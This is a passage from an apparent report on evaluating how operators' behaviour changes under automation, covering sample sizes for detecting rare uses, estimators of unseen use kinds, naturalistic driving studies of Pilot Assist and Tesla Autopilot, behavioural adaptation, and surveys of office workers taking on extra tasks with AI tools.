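### The chance of seeing a use at least once

Let *p* be the share of operators who would show a particular use during the test, and suppose the evaluator picks *n* operators at random from a large workforce. Each of them fails to show the use with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the use at least once is therefore

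1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). If 10% of clerks would rank repairs, this gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 clerks. If 1% would, it needs 299. For small values of *p*, the minimum is about 3/*p*.

| Share who show the use | Operators needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 5 operators | Chance with 15 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 97% | over 99% |
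| 20% | 14 | 67% | 96% |
| 10% | 29 | 41% | 79% |
| 5% | 59 | 23% | 54% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% | 14% |

If 29 clerks take part and none ranks repairs, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of its clerks would do so in the same conditions, but it can't conclude that none would. If 1% of a company's 5,000 operators adopt a use, that is 50 people, yet a test with 29 operators has only a one-in-four chance of revealing it. Usage logs are a better place to look for such rare uses, though analysts who leave out small groups to protect privacy may miss them there too.

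A test in a small workplace needs fewer people, because they make up a large part of the staff. If an office has 40 clerks and four of them would rank repairs, testing 21 is enough.

The evaluator also has to notice the use. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, note that finding a fault in a user interface requires the user to run into it and the experimenter to realise that this has happened. If an evaluator recognises a use in only half of the operators who show it, a use shown by 10% of operators is recognised in only 5%, and the number of operators needed rises from 29 to 59. Fox (2015), in *The Science of Usability Testing*, describes a study in which four evaluators watched recordings of the same test sessions. Together they reported 93 problems, but all four noticed only 20% of these, and 46% were each reported by only one evaluator.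 The researchers concluded that adding evaluators may help about as much as adding participants, which matters when clerks are hard to spare.

### The dispute over five users

Usability researchers have argued about this formula since the 1990s. Nielsen and Landauer fitted it to 11 studies, five in which users tried a system and six in which evaluators inspected one. On average, one person had a 31% chance of finding a given problem. At that rate, five people find 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of the problems, and many practitioners came to believe five users are enough.

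The paper supports this belief less than its reputation suggests. One user's chance of finding a given problem was only 12% for an office package with a spreadsheet and a word processor, and at that rate five users would find 47% of the problems. For one banking system, the chance was 21% for non-specialist evaluators and 58% for experts in both usability and that kind of system. From their cost estimates, Nielsen and Landauer calculated that the best number of test users for a medium-large project was 15. The return on each dollar was highest at about three users, and Nielsen and Landauer thought it sensible to test early versions lightly because each round of repairs can introduce new problems.

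In 2001 Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported a test in which five users were far too few. Eighteen people who already bought music online listed CDs they wanted and received money to buy them from a web shop. According to *Eight is Not Enough*, Perfetti's account from Spool's firm, they met 247 obstacles, and the first five users met only 35% of these. The firm estimated that the site had over 600 obstacles and that finding them all would take about 90 tests. That estimate goes far beyond the data, but users did keep meeting new obstacles up to the last session.

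Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people on one program, a weekly time sheet, and then drew random sets of different sizes from the 60. FDA reprints the results for 100 sets of each size:

| Users in the set | Problems found, average | Problems found, worst set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

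The average for five users is close to what the formula predicts with a rate of 31%, but some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others barely half. An evaluator runs only one test, so they can't tell whether their five users found nearly all the problems or only about half. The percentages also somewhat overstate how much was found, because they are shares of the problems the 60 users found together and leave out any that all 60 missed.

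Faulkner's results don't explain why the music shop was so different, but Syntagm's *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (2001) offers a convincing reason. Users in traditional tests carry out the same well-defined tasks, so they pass through the same parts of the system. Spool's shoppers chose their own goals, so someone who wanted "a CD my mom will like" might browse, while someone with a title in mind would use the search box, and they would meet different obstacles.

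Free play is much more like the music shop than the time sheet. Clerks who pursue their own cases will use the system in different ways, so only a small share of them may show any particular use. Five clerks may be enough for a scripted run in which everyone drafts replies to the same twenty letters, but they are too few for free play.

Fox, who works at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, suggests 5 to 10 participants per user group to find problems, and more if the users are diverse, the system is complex or there will be only one test. US agencies need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget to test ten or more people, so some stop at nine. If 10% of people would use a system in a particular way, there is a 61% chance that at least one of nine operators will do so.

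### Common uses and rare ones

An average value of *p* can be badly misleading when some uses are common and others are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the housing assistant has ten unplanned uses. Each clerk has a 60% chance of showing each of the first five and a 2% chance of showing each of the other five. The average is 31%, the same as in Nielsen and Landauer's studies.

| Clerks tested | Uses found, according to the average | Uses found, on the real figures |
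|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

After 15 clerks, the evaluator who relies on the average believes the search is complete, but nearly four of the ten uses are still missing. Relying on the average always makes the search look more complete than it is. The common uses appear almost at once and keep reappearing, which raises the average without adding anything new, while the chance of finding the rare ones hardly changes.

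Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others. They argued that a single average would still work, because independent random processes of this type add up to another of the same type. Their argument holds for the total number of sightings, including repeats, but not for the number of different problems, which their formula predicts.

Their data on the office package show the effect. Fifteen users found 145 problems, 76 of which were each found by only one user. Averaged over every possible order of the users, the last one added 76/15, or about five, new problems, while the fitted curve implies about three. Discoveries were therefore tailing off more slowly than the formula predicted, even in a test with set tasks.

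### FDA's minimum of 15

FDA recommends at least 15 participants for the final test of a medical device's user interface, or at least 15 from each group if the device has distinct groups of users, such as nurses and patients. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use it.

FDA bases the number on Faulkner's results, in which doubling the set from 15 to 30 users added less than two percentage points on average. It doesn't claim that 15 is statistically correct. It considers a formula for the correct number extremely difficult to develop, since nobody knows beforehand how likely each problem is to appear, and it describes the test as mainly a qualitative search for causes. According to National Academies slides on the reasoning behind the number, studies with the statistical power of clinical trials would need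 hundreds or thousands of participants, but tests with 45 to 90 people and extensive questioning have a "decent chance" of detecting critical errors.

The advice is still current. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) found that the August 2026 revision did not fundamentally change what the FDA expects of these tests.

For finding unplanned uses, the choice of the 15 people is a bigger weakness than their number. FDA wants participants who represent the intended users, which excludes the sister who borrows a patient's glucose meter. Her use has a *p* of zero among the people in the test, and recruiting another hundred patients would not change that. An evaluator can partly fix this by inviting a few people from neighbouring jobs. In the housing office, these could be members of the repairs team, who will probably get access to the assistant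 eventually.

### Many sessions with the same people

Sessions with the same person are not independent, so ten clerks with 30 sessions each can't replace the 299 clerks needed to find a use with a *p* of 1%. Suppose that 10% of clerks are inclined to rank repairs and the rest would never think of it. The chance that a group of ten includes at least one inclined clerk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, however many sessions each clerk completes.

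Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *n* people have *m* sessions each, the sessions are worth about

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people rather than between one person's sessions. If ρ is 0, the ten clerks' sessions are worth the full 300, and if ρ is 1, they are worth ten. At 0.2 they are worth about 44. The correction comes from the study of averages, so it is only a guide to the chance of seeing something at least once.

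Colleagues are not fully independent of one another either. If one clerk shows the others a trick on Monday, eight people may be using it by Friday. Those eight users are good evidence that the use spreads, but they represent only one invention. Six clerks from each of five offices will probably reveal more kinds of use than thirty from one office.

Repeated sessions are still valuable because they show what people do after practice. The FDA asks companies to justify how often participants use a device in a test. It recommends a single session for a defibrillator sold to the public, because users get only one attempt in real life. It suggests several sessions for devices that people use often and have to learn. Clerks use an assistant every day, so a single session would not represent their work well.

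### Estimating what the test missed

Once the test is over, the evaluator can estimate how much it missed from the uses that appeared only once or twice. Suppose that free play in the housing office produced 400 off-plan episodes, meaning those that departed from the function allocation. The coders sorted them into 25 kinds:

| | Kinds | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once | 10 | 10 |
| Seen twice | 5 | 10 |
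| Seen more often | 10 | 380 |
| Total | 25 | 400 |

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of episodes. Here it is 10/400, so about 2.5% of future off-plan episodes should belong to kinds that the test did not reveal. If we compare each episode with the other 399, exactly ten are of a kind that does not appear among the others. The next episode should be of a new kind about as often, or 10 times in 400.

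Even a 2.5% share adds up to many episodes as use grows. If the office goes on to produce 20,000 off-plan episodes a year, about 500 of them will be of kinds that nobody saw in the test.

The Chao1 estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao devised, gives the number of kinds instead. If *S* is the number of kinds seen, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, the estimated total is

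*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 25 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 35.

About ten kinds therefore remain unseen. This estimate can be derived by assuming that all the rare kinds are equally common, each with an average of λ episodes in a test of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events, the number of kinds seen once is then λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once. The table shows ten kinds seen once and five seen twice, so 5 = (λ/2) × 10, which makes λ 1 and the number never seen 10/1 = 10. If some rare kinds are rarer than others, the true number is higher, so Chao1 is best read as a minimum.

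Both estimates assume that the episodes are independent. Good–Turing also assumes that future work will involve operators, cases and conditions similar to those in the test. Chao1 estimates only the number of kinds that could have appeared under the test conditions, and does not forecast future episodes. Neither estimate shows what the missing kinds are or how much harm they could do.

The independence assumption is doubtful here because one clerk may account for dozens of episodes. A simple remedy is to count clerks instead of episodes. Suppose that 20 clerks took part, that 14 of the 25 kinds came from only one clerk each, and that exactly two clerks showed each of another four. A version of the formula for this situation, called Chao2, multiplies the added term by (20 − 1)/20:

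25 + 0.95 × 14² / (2 × 4) ≈ 48.

The estimated number of missing kinds rises from 10 to 23. Because the gap is so large, the evaluator should report either 23 or both figures. The estimate of 10 comes from counting each repetition of a clerk's habit as a new decision.

The results also depend on how finely the coders divide the uses. If they merge two kinds seen once, such as translating a letter and translating a leaflet, into one kind seen twice, the Chao1 estimate falls from 35 to about 29. Coders can easily disagree about such cases. In another study that Fox describes, four laboratories tested the same calendar program and reported 162 problems, of which only 13 came from more than one laboratory. The coders should therefore agree on the rules for merging before anyone calculates an estimate.

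The evaluator can make these calculations during the test. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewing and extending the five-user assumption*, proposed monitoring discovery while a test is running and using the results to decide how to continue. For example, in free play, the evaluator could recruit more clerks until the Good–Turing share falls below 1%. The evaluator should choose the threshold and the dates for checking it in advance, because someone who checks every afternoon and stops at the first low figure will tend to stop too early.

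### Uses that take weeks to appear

So far *p* has been fixed, but the share of operators who have shown a use grows as the test goes on. If nobody thinks of ranking repairs before the fourth week, *p* is zero throughout a three-week test. The chance of seeing the use is then 1 − 1ⁿ = 0, however many clerks take part.

Suppose the evaluator has 180 clerk-weeks available, enough for 60 clerks to work for three weeks or 20 clerks for nine. If no clerk ranks repairs before the fourth week but 10% have done so by the end of the ninth, the three-week test is certain to miss the use, while the nine-week test has an 88% chance of showing it. If instead every clerk has a 1% chance of discovering the use in any week, starting with the first, only the total number of clerk-weeks matters, and both tests have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 84% of showing it.

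The evaluator rarely knows beforehand which of these is closer to the truth, so combining them makes sense. Forty clerks could take part for three weeks, and ten of them could stay for another six, which also comes to 180 clerk-weeks. This test has the same 84% chance of revealing the steady use and a 65% chance of revealing the late one.

Some delays occur because clerks may need weeks to learn what the assistant does well, and longer to trust it with anything important. An evaluator can shorten these delays by including a few people who have used a similar assistant elsewhere for months, though they may bring habits that the office's own clerks would never develop.

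Other delays depend on the time of year. If the office reviews all its rents in March, a test in June won't show what clerks do with the assistant when two thousand tenants write in at once. The evaluator can stage a backlog with old letters, but the arguments between departments that come with it are much harder to stage. *Three Contexts for Evaluating Organizational Usability* similarly distinguishes the match between a user and a system, which evaluators can largely study in a laboratory, from the match between the system and the organisation, which they have to study while people use the system for real work. The article suggests studying the organisational match in a pilot before launch, during the launch and in later use. Ranking repairs moves work from one team to another, so its effects on the organisation are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

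Evaluators can check whether operators were still inventing uses when the test ended by applying the Good–Turing estimate to the first half of the recorded episodes and comparing the result with the second half. If the first 200 episodes include eight kinds of use seen only once, about 4% of the next 200, or eight episodes, should be of new kinds. If 30 are, the clerks' work has probably changed during the test, and an estimate based on all 400 episodes will be too low. A result close to eight is less informative, because a use that starts in week ten won't appear in the records of a nine-week test.

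## How are extra tasks detected when automation frees the operator's attention?

In a partly automated (Level 2) car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Drivers' hands and feet have little to do, and some drivers start texting or eating, although supervising the system still needs their full attention. Researchers have filmed these drivers for weeks or months, so there are better counts of extra tasks in cars than in most offices.

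Drivers also text and eat in ordinary cars, so an evaluator can attribute to the automation only the difference between the same drivers' behavior with and without it.

### Cameras in the car

Researchers fit a car with cameras and sensors, then let people drive it wherever they normally would. Many studies lend participants a car for about a month. In work for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Virginia Tech researchers also used records of people who drove their own cars for a year.

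Trained coders review the video afterwards. Some record tasks, such as holding a phone or reaching for an object, and others record where the driver looks and for how long. A glance away from the road usually counts as long if it lasts more than two seconds. The car's electronic signals, or a camera pointed at the dashboard, show when the automation was on.

Comparing the same driver with the automation on and off removes differences between people, such as age or phone habits. The roads can still differ, because drivers tend to switch the automation on where driving is easy, and they might have picked up the phone there anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only driving on similar roads.

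### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one of the most detailed trials. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 commuters around Boston who each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but drivers are meant to keep their hands on the wheel. Participants had about 90 minutes of training and then drove the car as they would their own.

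Coders marked tasks that lasted at least half a second. The researchers kept one data point per second, and only from highway driving above 25 mph, which left 138.8 hours, or about 500,000 data points. These come from only 29 people, so they are far from independent, and the statistical model accounts for repeated observations of the same person.

Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of time each group spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

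| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (before the updates) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (after the first) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (after both) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second two weeks, the share of their Pilot Assist time that they spent on other tasks more than tripled. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks from the start.

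An average for the month would hide the change in groups A and B. When weeks are weighted by hours driven, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual time on other tasks, and group B spent 11% and 12%. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a press release, states that all three groups did other tasks more often with Pilot Assist, which is true of the last two weeks but not of the month as a whole.

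The size of the change is also uncertain. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second two weeks, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of activity among ten people. One driver doing a single long task, such as eating breakfast, could account for much of it. Studies like this usually report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of seeing a task in two conditions. For group B in the second two weeks, the odds were 0.247 / 0.753 = 0.33 with Pilot Assist and 0.096 / 0.904 = 0.11 without it, a ratio of about 3.1. The researchers' model gives 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 5.5. For groups A and C, the intervals for the same comparison include 1, so those differences may be due to chance.

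What evaluators detect also depends on which tasks they code. Between the two halves of the month, group B's use of phones and screens with Pilot Assist fell from 6.7% of the time to 1.3%, while eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. An evaluator who had coded only phone and screen use would have concluded that these drivers were becoming more attentive.

Even a broad list of tasks does not cover every driver's behavior. One driver in group C steered with a leg for long stretches, and dark clothing against a dark interior sometimes made this hard to see on the video. The researchers counted steering with a leg as steering by hand.

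Group C may have behaved differently for several reasons. For this group, the researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways, and the training put more emphasis on the system's benefits. These drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, against about ten minutes in group A. They may have passed through the cautious stage in their first few days, which a comparison of two-week periods cannot show. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the study, also suggests that heavy use on roads where the system performs well led to distraction sooner. Evaluators should measure experience in hours of use as well as in weeks.

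An earlier paper from the same project had found little difference at the start and a large one later. Reagan, its lead author, said in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers were over twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. Those results came from an earlier version of group A's data, and only groups B and C were new in the later paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

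### Learning how long the car will wait

Car makers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car's Autopilot sensed the driver's hands only through small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a short time, it showed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

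The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated past the first reminder. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

Between the first and fourth weeks, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, but first reminders rose by 26%, according to IIHS. Video showed drivers looking away and doing other things more often around the alerts, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert stopped. They had learned how long the system would wait and what response it required. A safety team that watched only escalations would have thought the drivers were improving.

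The trial is small, and it does not compare how the same drivers behave when driving manually. Its strength is that it pairs the system's warnings with film of the driver. The warning log alone shows only that someone nudged the wheel, which a person can do while reading a message.

### Glances before taking over

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analyzes 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off on the highway without an emergency. The footage comes from a wider MIT study of vehicle technology that has been filming drivers since 2016. The paper compares each driver's glances just before and just after the switch, so the driver is the same and the stretch of road is nearly the same.

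Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. They made fewer driving-related glances, such as at the mirrors, and most often looked down or at the central screen area. With Autopilot on, 22% of these downward glances exceeded the time limit, according to the abstract quoted in Free Press Journal's *Electric vehicle maker Tesla Autopilot results in decreased driver attention*. The figure for manual driving was about 4%, according to CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot*.

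These figures are percentages of glances, although CarAdvice describes them as percentages of drivers, and the difference is large. If 22% of glances are long and glances are independent, a driver who looks down ten times has a 92% chance of at least one long glance (1 − 0.78¹⁰).

Matching the moments so closely limits the comparison. The seconds before a switch are not typical of a whole trip, because a driver about to take over may be checking something or finishing a message. The comparison also cannot show how a driver changed between the first days and later months. Another MIT analysis, *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), examines which steering movements and speed changes lead to Autopilot switching off. It draws on three years of recordings, but from only two drivers on 98 trips.

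### A larger study that found no link

By contrast, the largest of these trials with a clear result found no link between extra tasks and the use of automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had researchers lend ten partly automated vehicles to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both steering and speed control active. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* reports that drivers did other tasks, but these "were not related to feature use".

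This is strong evidence that partial automation does not always lead to extra tasks. It is weaker evidence that extra tasks do not develop with practice, because four weeks may be too short for them to develop, and an average over that period can hide a change like the one in groups A and B.

A study with a longer period of practice did find an increase in extra tasks. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, filmed people on their commutes for six to eight weeks and surveyed them along the way. As drivers gained experience, they reported more unrelated activities with the automation on, which matched the video, according to the summary from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023). They were also less likely to report using the automation in riskier road conditions, so they still used some judgement about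 when to relax. Their trust in the system did not appear to influence how they rated their attention, so a trust questionnaire is a doubtful way to predict who will stop watching the road.

### The Tesla Autopilot case

When Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, cautioned that drivers had to keep paying attention (AgriNews, 2023). The company still requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, both for Autopilot and for its more capable system, Full Self-Driving.

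NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in May 2016 and closed the case without identifying a defect trend. By then Tesla had added a rule that locked out drivers who ignored the warnings. A second investigation reached a different result. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, for example because there was too little information or another driver was at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

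- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to;
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions;
- 111 in which it left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

The investigators had no film of most drivers' behaviour over the preceding weeks, so they worked backwards from the crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which they could calculate this. At 60 mph, a car travels about 130 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

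The agency concluded that Tesla had combined a highly capable system with weak checks on the driver, and that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role. "Foreseeable misuse" resembles the legal term in the EU AI Act, but here it covers different kinds of behaviour. Driving with Autopilot on slippery roads, against Tesla's recommendations, is an unintended use. Failing to watch a dry road is over-reliance, and the driver may or may not have been doing an extra task.

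Late braking shows that drivers were not ready, but not whether they were texting or daydreaming. Crash records also leave out trips on which someone texted and arrived safely. They don't cover all crashes either, because Tesla mostly receives data on those that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The investigation is therefore good evidence that inattention with Autopilot caused serious harm, but poor evidence of how common that inattention was. It also found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged.

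On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, and promised a software update with more effective warnings. Four months later, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Updated cars had been in 20 further crashes of the same three kinds, and part of the remedy was a setting that owners had to choose and could easily reverse. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

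According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the recalled cars had the software update by January 2026, but this figure doesn't measure anything about the drivers. Two other investigations concern Full Self-Driving. The agency opened one in October 2025 into traffic violations, covering 2.9 million cars, and in March 2026 it escalated another into how 3.2 million cars handle poor visibility.

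In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on misuse of both systems. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Such videos can show that a behaviour occurs, but people post them because they are striking, so a rising count may reflect more filming. Two months later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes from federal filings, parts of which the public cannot read. A filing that lists the system as engaged does not by itself show what the driver was doing.

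Ford, like Tesla, has had this problem. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, considered two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's alcohol impairment and distraction, probably by a phone, and also noted possible effects of cannabis. It traced the distraction to over-reliance on the automation. When several causes are present, a single crash cannot show how much the automation contributed. In a press release, the board recommended better recording of crash data and better monitoring of drivers, among other measures.

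### Behavioural adaptation

When the road, the car or the rules change, people may change their behaviour in ways the designers did not intend. Psychologists call this behavioural adaptation. People often offset part of a safety gain by taking more risks while driving or by doing additional activities. Behavioural adaptation resembles the law of stretched systems, but it can occur without a backlog of work.

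Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) described the best-known trial, which took place in Munich in the 1980s. A taxi company ran some cars with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and otherwise similar cars without them. The company's taxis had 747 accidents over three years, and the cars with anti-lock brakes had no better accident record than the others. Observers posing as passengers rated the driving on 113 trips. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic.

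The drivers appear to have used up the entire gain. The share they used up is 1 − *a*/*g*, where *g* is the reduction in crashes that engineers would expect if nobody drove differently, and *a* is the reduction that actually occurs. If better brakes should prevent 20% of crashes but prevent only 15%, the share is a quarter. In Munich it was about 100%, though nobody knows *g* exactly, and if *g* was small, the trial could easily have missed it.

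Taxi drivers also have an unusual reason to hurry, because a faster trip leaves time for another fare. When the company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, its accident rate dropped. This comparison has no control group, but it suggests drivers' incentives affected how they used the brakes.

Evidence from ordinary drivers does not support full compensation, in which drivers always cancel a device's whole safety gain by changing how they drive. Kahane and Dang analysed US crash data for NHTSA in 2009 and found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by about 6% in passenger cars, although their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. The results are better for crash-avoidance systems. Reagan and colleagues cite a series of studies in which vehicles with these systems had significantly fewer crashes than vehicles without them.

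Safety systems such as automatic emergency braking change everyday driving less than systems designed for comfort, such as Pilot Assist. A driver may go for months without noticing automatic emergency braking. Automatic steering frees attention on every trip, so drivers have much more opportunity to adapt to it. The same system can also have opposing effects on safety. In field studies, drivers with adaptive cruise control left longer gaps and braked more gently, but they also did more secondary tasks. An evaluator who measured only the gaps would have recorded a safety gain and missed the extra tasks.

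### Workload questionnaires and added-task tests

Evaluators often ask operators how demanding a system is to use. On a common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, operators rate their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after a task. The questionnaire is cheap and works in almost any job, but it does not show when demand peaked during the task. People also may not count an enjoyable activity as load, so a driver who watched a video with Autopilot on could truthfully report an easy trip.

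An added-task test measures spare attention more directly. In the detection response task, the driver presses a button each time a small light or vibration comes on, which happens every few seconds. Slower responses and more misses indicate that the main job is taking up more attention. Strayer and colleagues used this task before and after their drivers' weeks of practice, and also recorded electrical activity in the brain during these sessions.

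| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | Short peaks, and extra tasks that feel easy |
| Added-task test | How much attention is spare at a given moment | What people do with it outside the test |
| Video | Which visible tasks people take on | Daydreaming, and tasks missing from the coding list |

Neither the questionnaire nor the added-task test counts extra tasks, and both may give their best results just before such tasks appear. In an invented example, a driver responds to the light in 450 milliseconds when driving manually and in 380 on the first day with automation. The evaluator correctly concludes that the automation has reduced the workload. A month later, the driver has started answering messages on the way to work, and responds in 520 milliseconds when tested while doing so. The workload is now higher than it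 was without automation because answering messages takes more attention than the automation freed.

The evaluator might not obtain that last figure. Drivers in a formal session know they are being tested, and pressing the button takes some of the attention that would otherwise go to the phone. The second session could therefore produce 380 milliseconds again, even if a camera shows the driver messaging on the next day's commute.

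An evaluator can use a low workload score to decide where to look for extra tasks, although people may instead rest or, in a car at night, fall asleep. If the housing clerks rate their work as much easier in their first week with the assistant, the evaluator should ask them straight away what they have been putting off for lack of time, and keep sampling their activities for the next few months.

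## What tasks do office workers add when they get AI tools?

Researchers rarely film office workers for weeks, as they have filmed drivers, so they mostly learn about extra tasks by watching people work or asking them about it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, did both at a US technology company with about 200 employees. The study ran from April to December 2025, according to Willison's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). Ye told Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that she was regularly on site, watched people work, attended meetings and held more than 40 interviews across departments.

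The employees, who had broad access to generative AI, took on more work, often without being asked. Some of it would previously have been someone else's job, and some might not have been attempted at all. They worked during what had been breaks, sending prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also did several tasks at once, for example by running AI agents in the background during a meeting, and returned to tasks they had long put off.

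An evaluator should count tasks taken over from colleagues separately from new ones, because taking over a task may not add to the company's total work. If a salesperson writes a small program instead of asking the software team for it, the salesperson has more work and the software team has less, unless the software team later has to fix the program.

Ye asked people to walk her through their work and discussed what had changed since AI arrived. She asked what they now attempted that they wouldn't have attempted before, how they divided their time, and how they felt at the end of the day. The first question probably works better than asking whether people do work outside their job, because employees had come to count more things as part of their job and could truthfully have said no. The last question revealed a contrast that an observer watching people at their desks could have missed.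 People described momentum while they were prompting and experimenting, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

The study had no similar company without AI tools for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the extra work AI caused. Over eight months, a technology company of 200 people may win a large customer or lose staff, and either would redistribute work among employees. Employees also had to remember how they used to work. Ye and Ranganathan started without a fixed hypothesis and noticed the pattern during the study. This is a good way to find something unexpected, but they would need new observations to test it. They still describe the research as in progress.

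### Surveys by AI companies

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Examples included interactive data dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so about 16% of all their work (0.27 × 0.59) was new in this sense.

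Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked about work that "wouldn't have happened otherwise", and explained that this meant nobody would have done it. That excludes tasks that moved from one worker to another. For example, one engineer who normally worked on back-end systems used Claude to build a complex user interface. If a colleague would eventually have built it, the interface was an extra task for the engineer but does not belong in the 27%. The question also covers only work done with Claude, so it would miss the housing clerk's telephone calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its data do not show how people used the time they saved.

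Respondents chose from five bands, the lowest being 0–20%, and had no option for "none". If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, someone whose true answer was zero counted as 10%. The true average could then be anywhere from 17% to 37%, even if everyone picked the right band.

The sample was not random either. Sixty-eight people answered posts in internal chat channels, and 64 of the 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly replied. The first question asked for their name, so they were not anonymous when they gave their employer their opinions of its product. Anthropic warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. The company also searched transcripts of its staff's coding sessions and classed 8.6% of the tasks as fixes for minor annoyances that people would usually put off. This evidence supports the survey and does not rely on memory.

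OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Three-quarters said they could now complete tasks they previously could not, such as automating a spreadsheet or reviewing code. This measures ability, not how often workers do these tasks, so someone who automated one spreadsheet and never did it again could answer yes.

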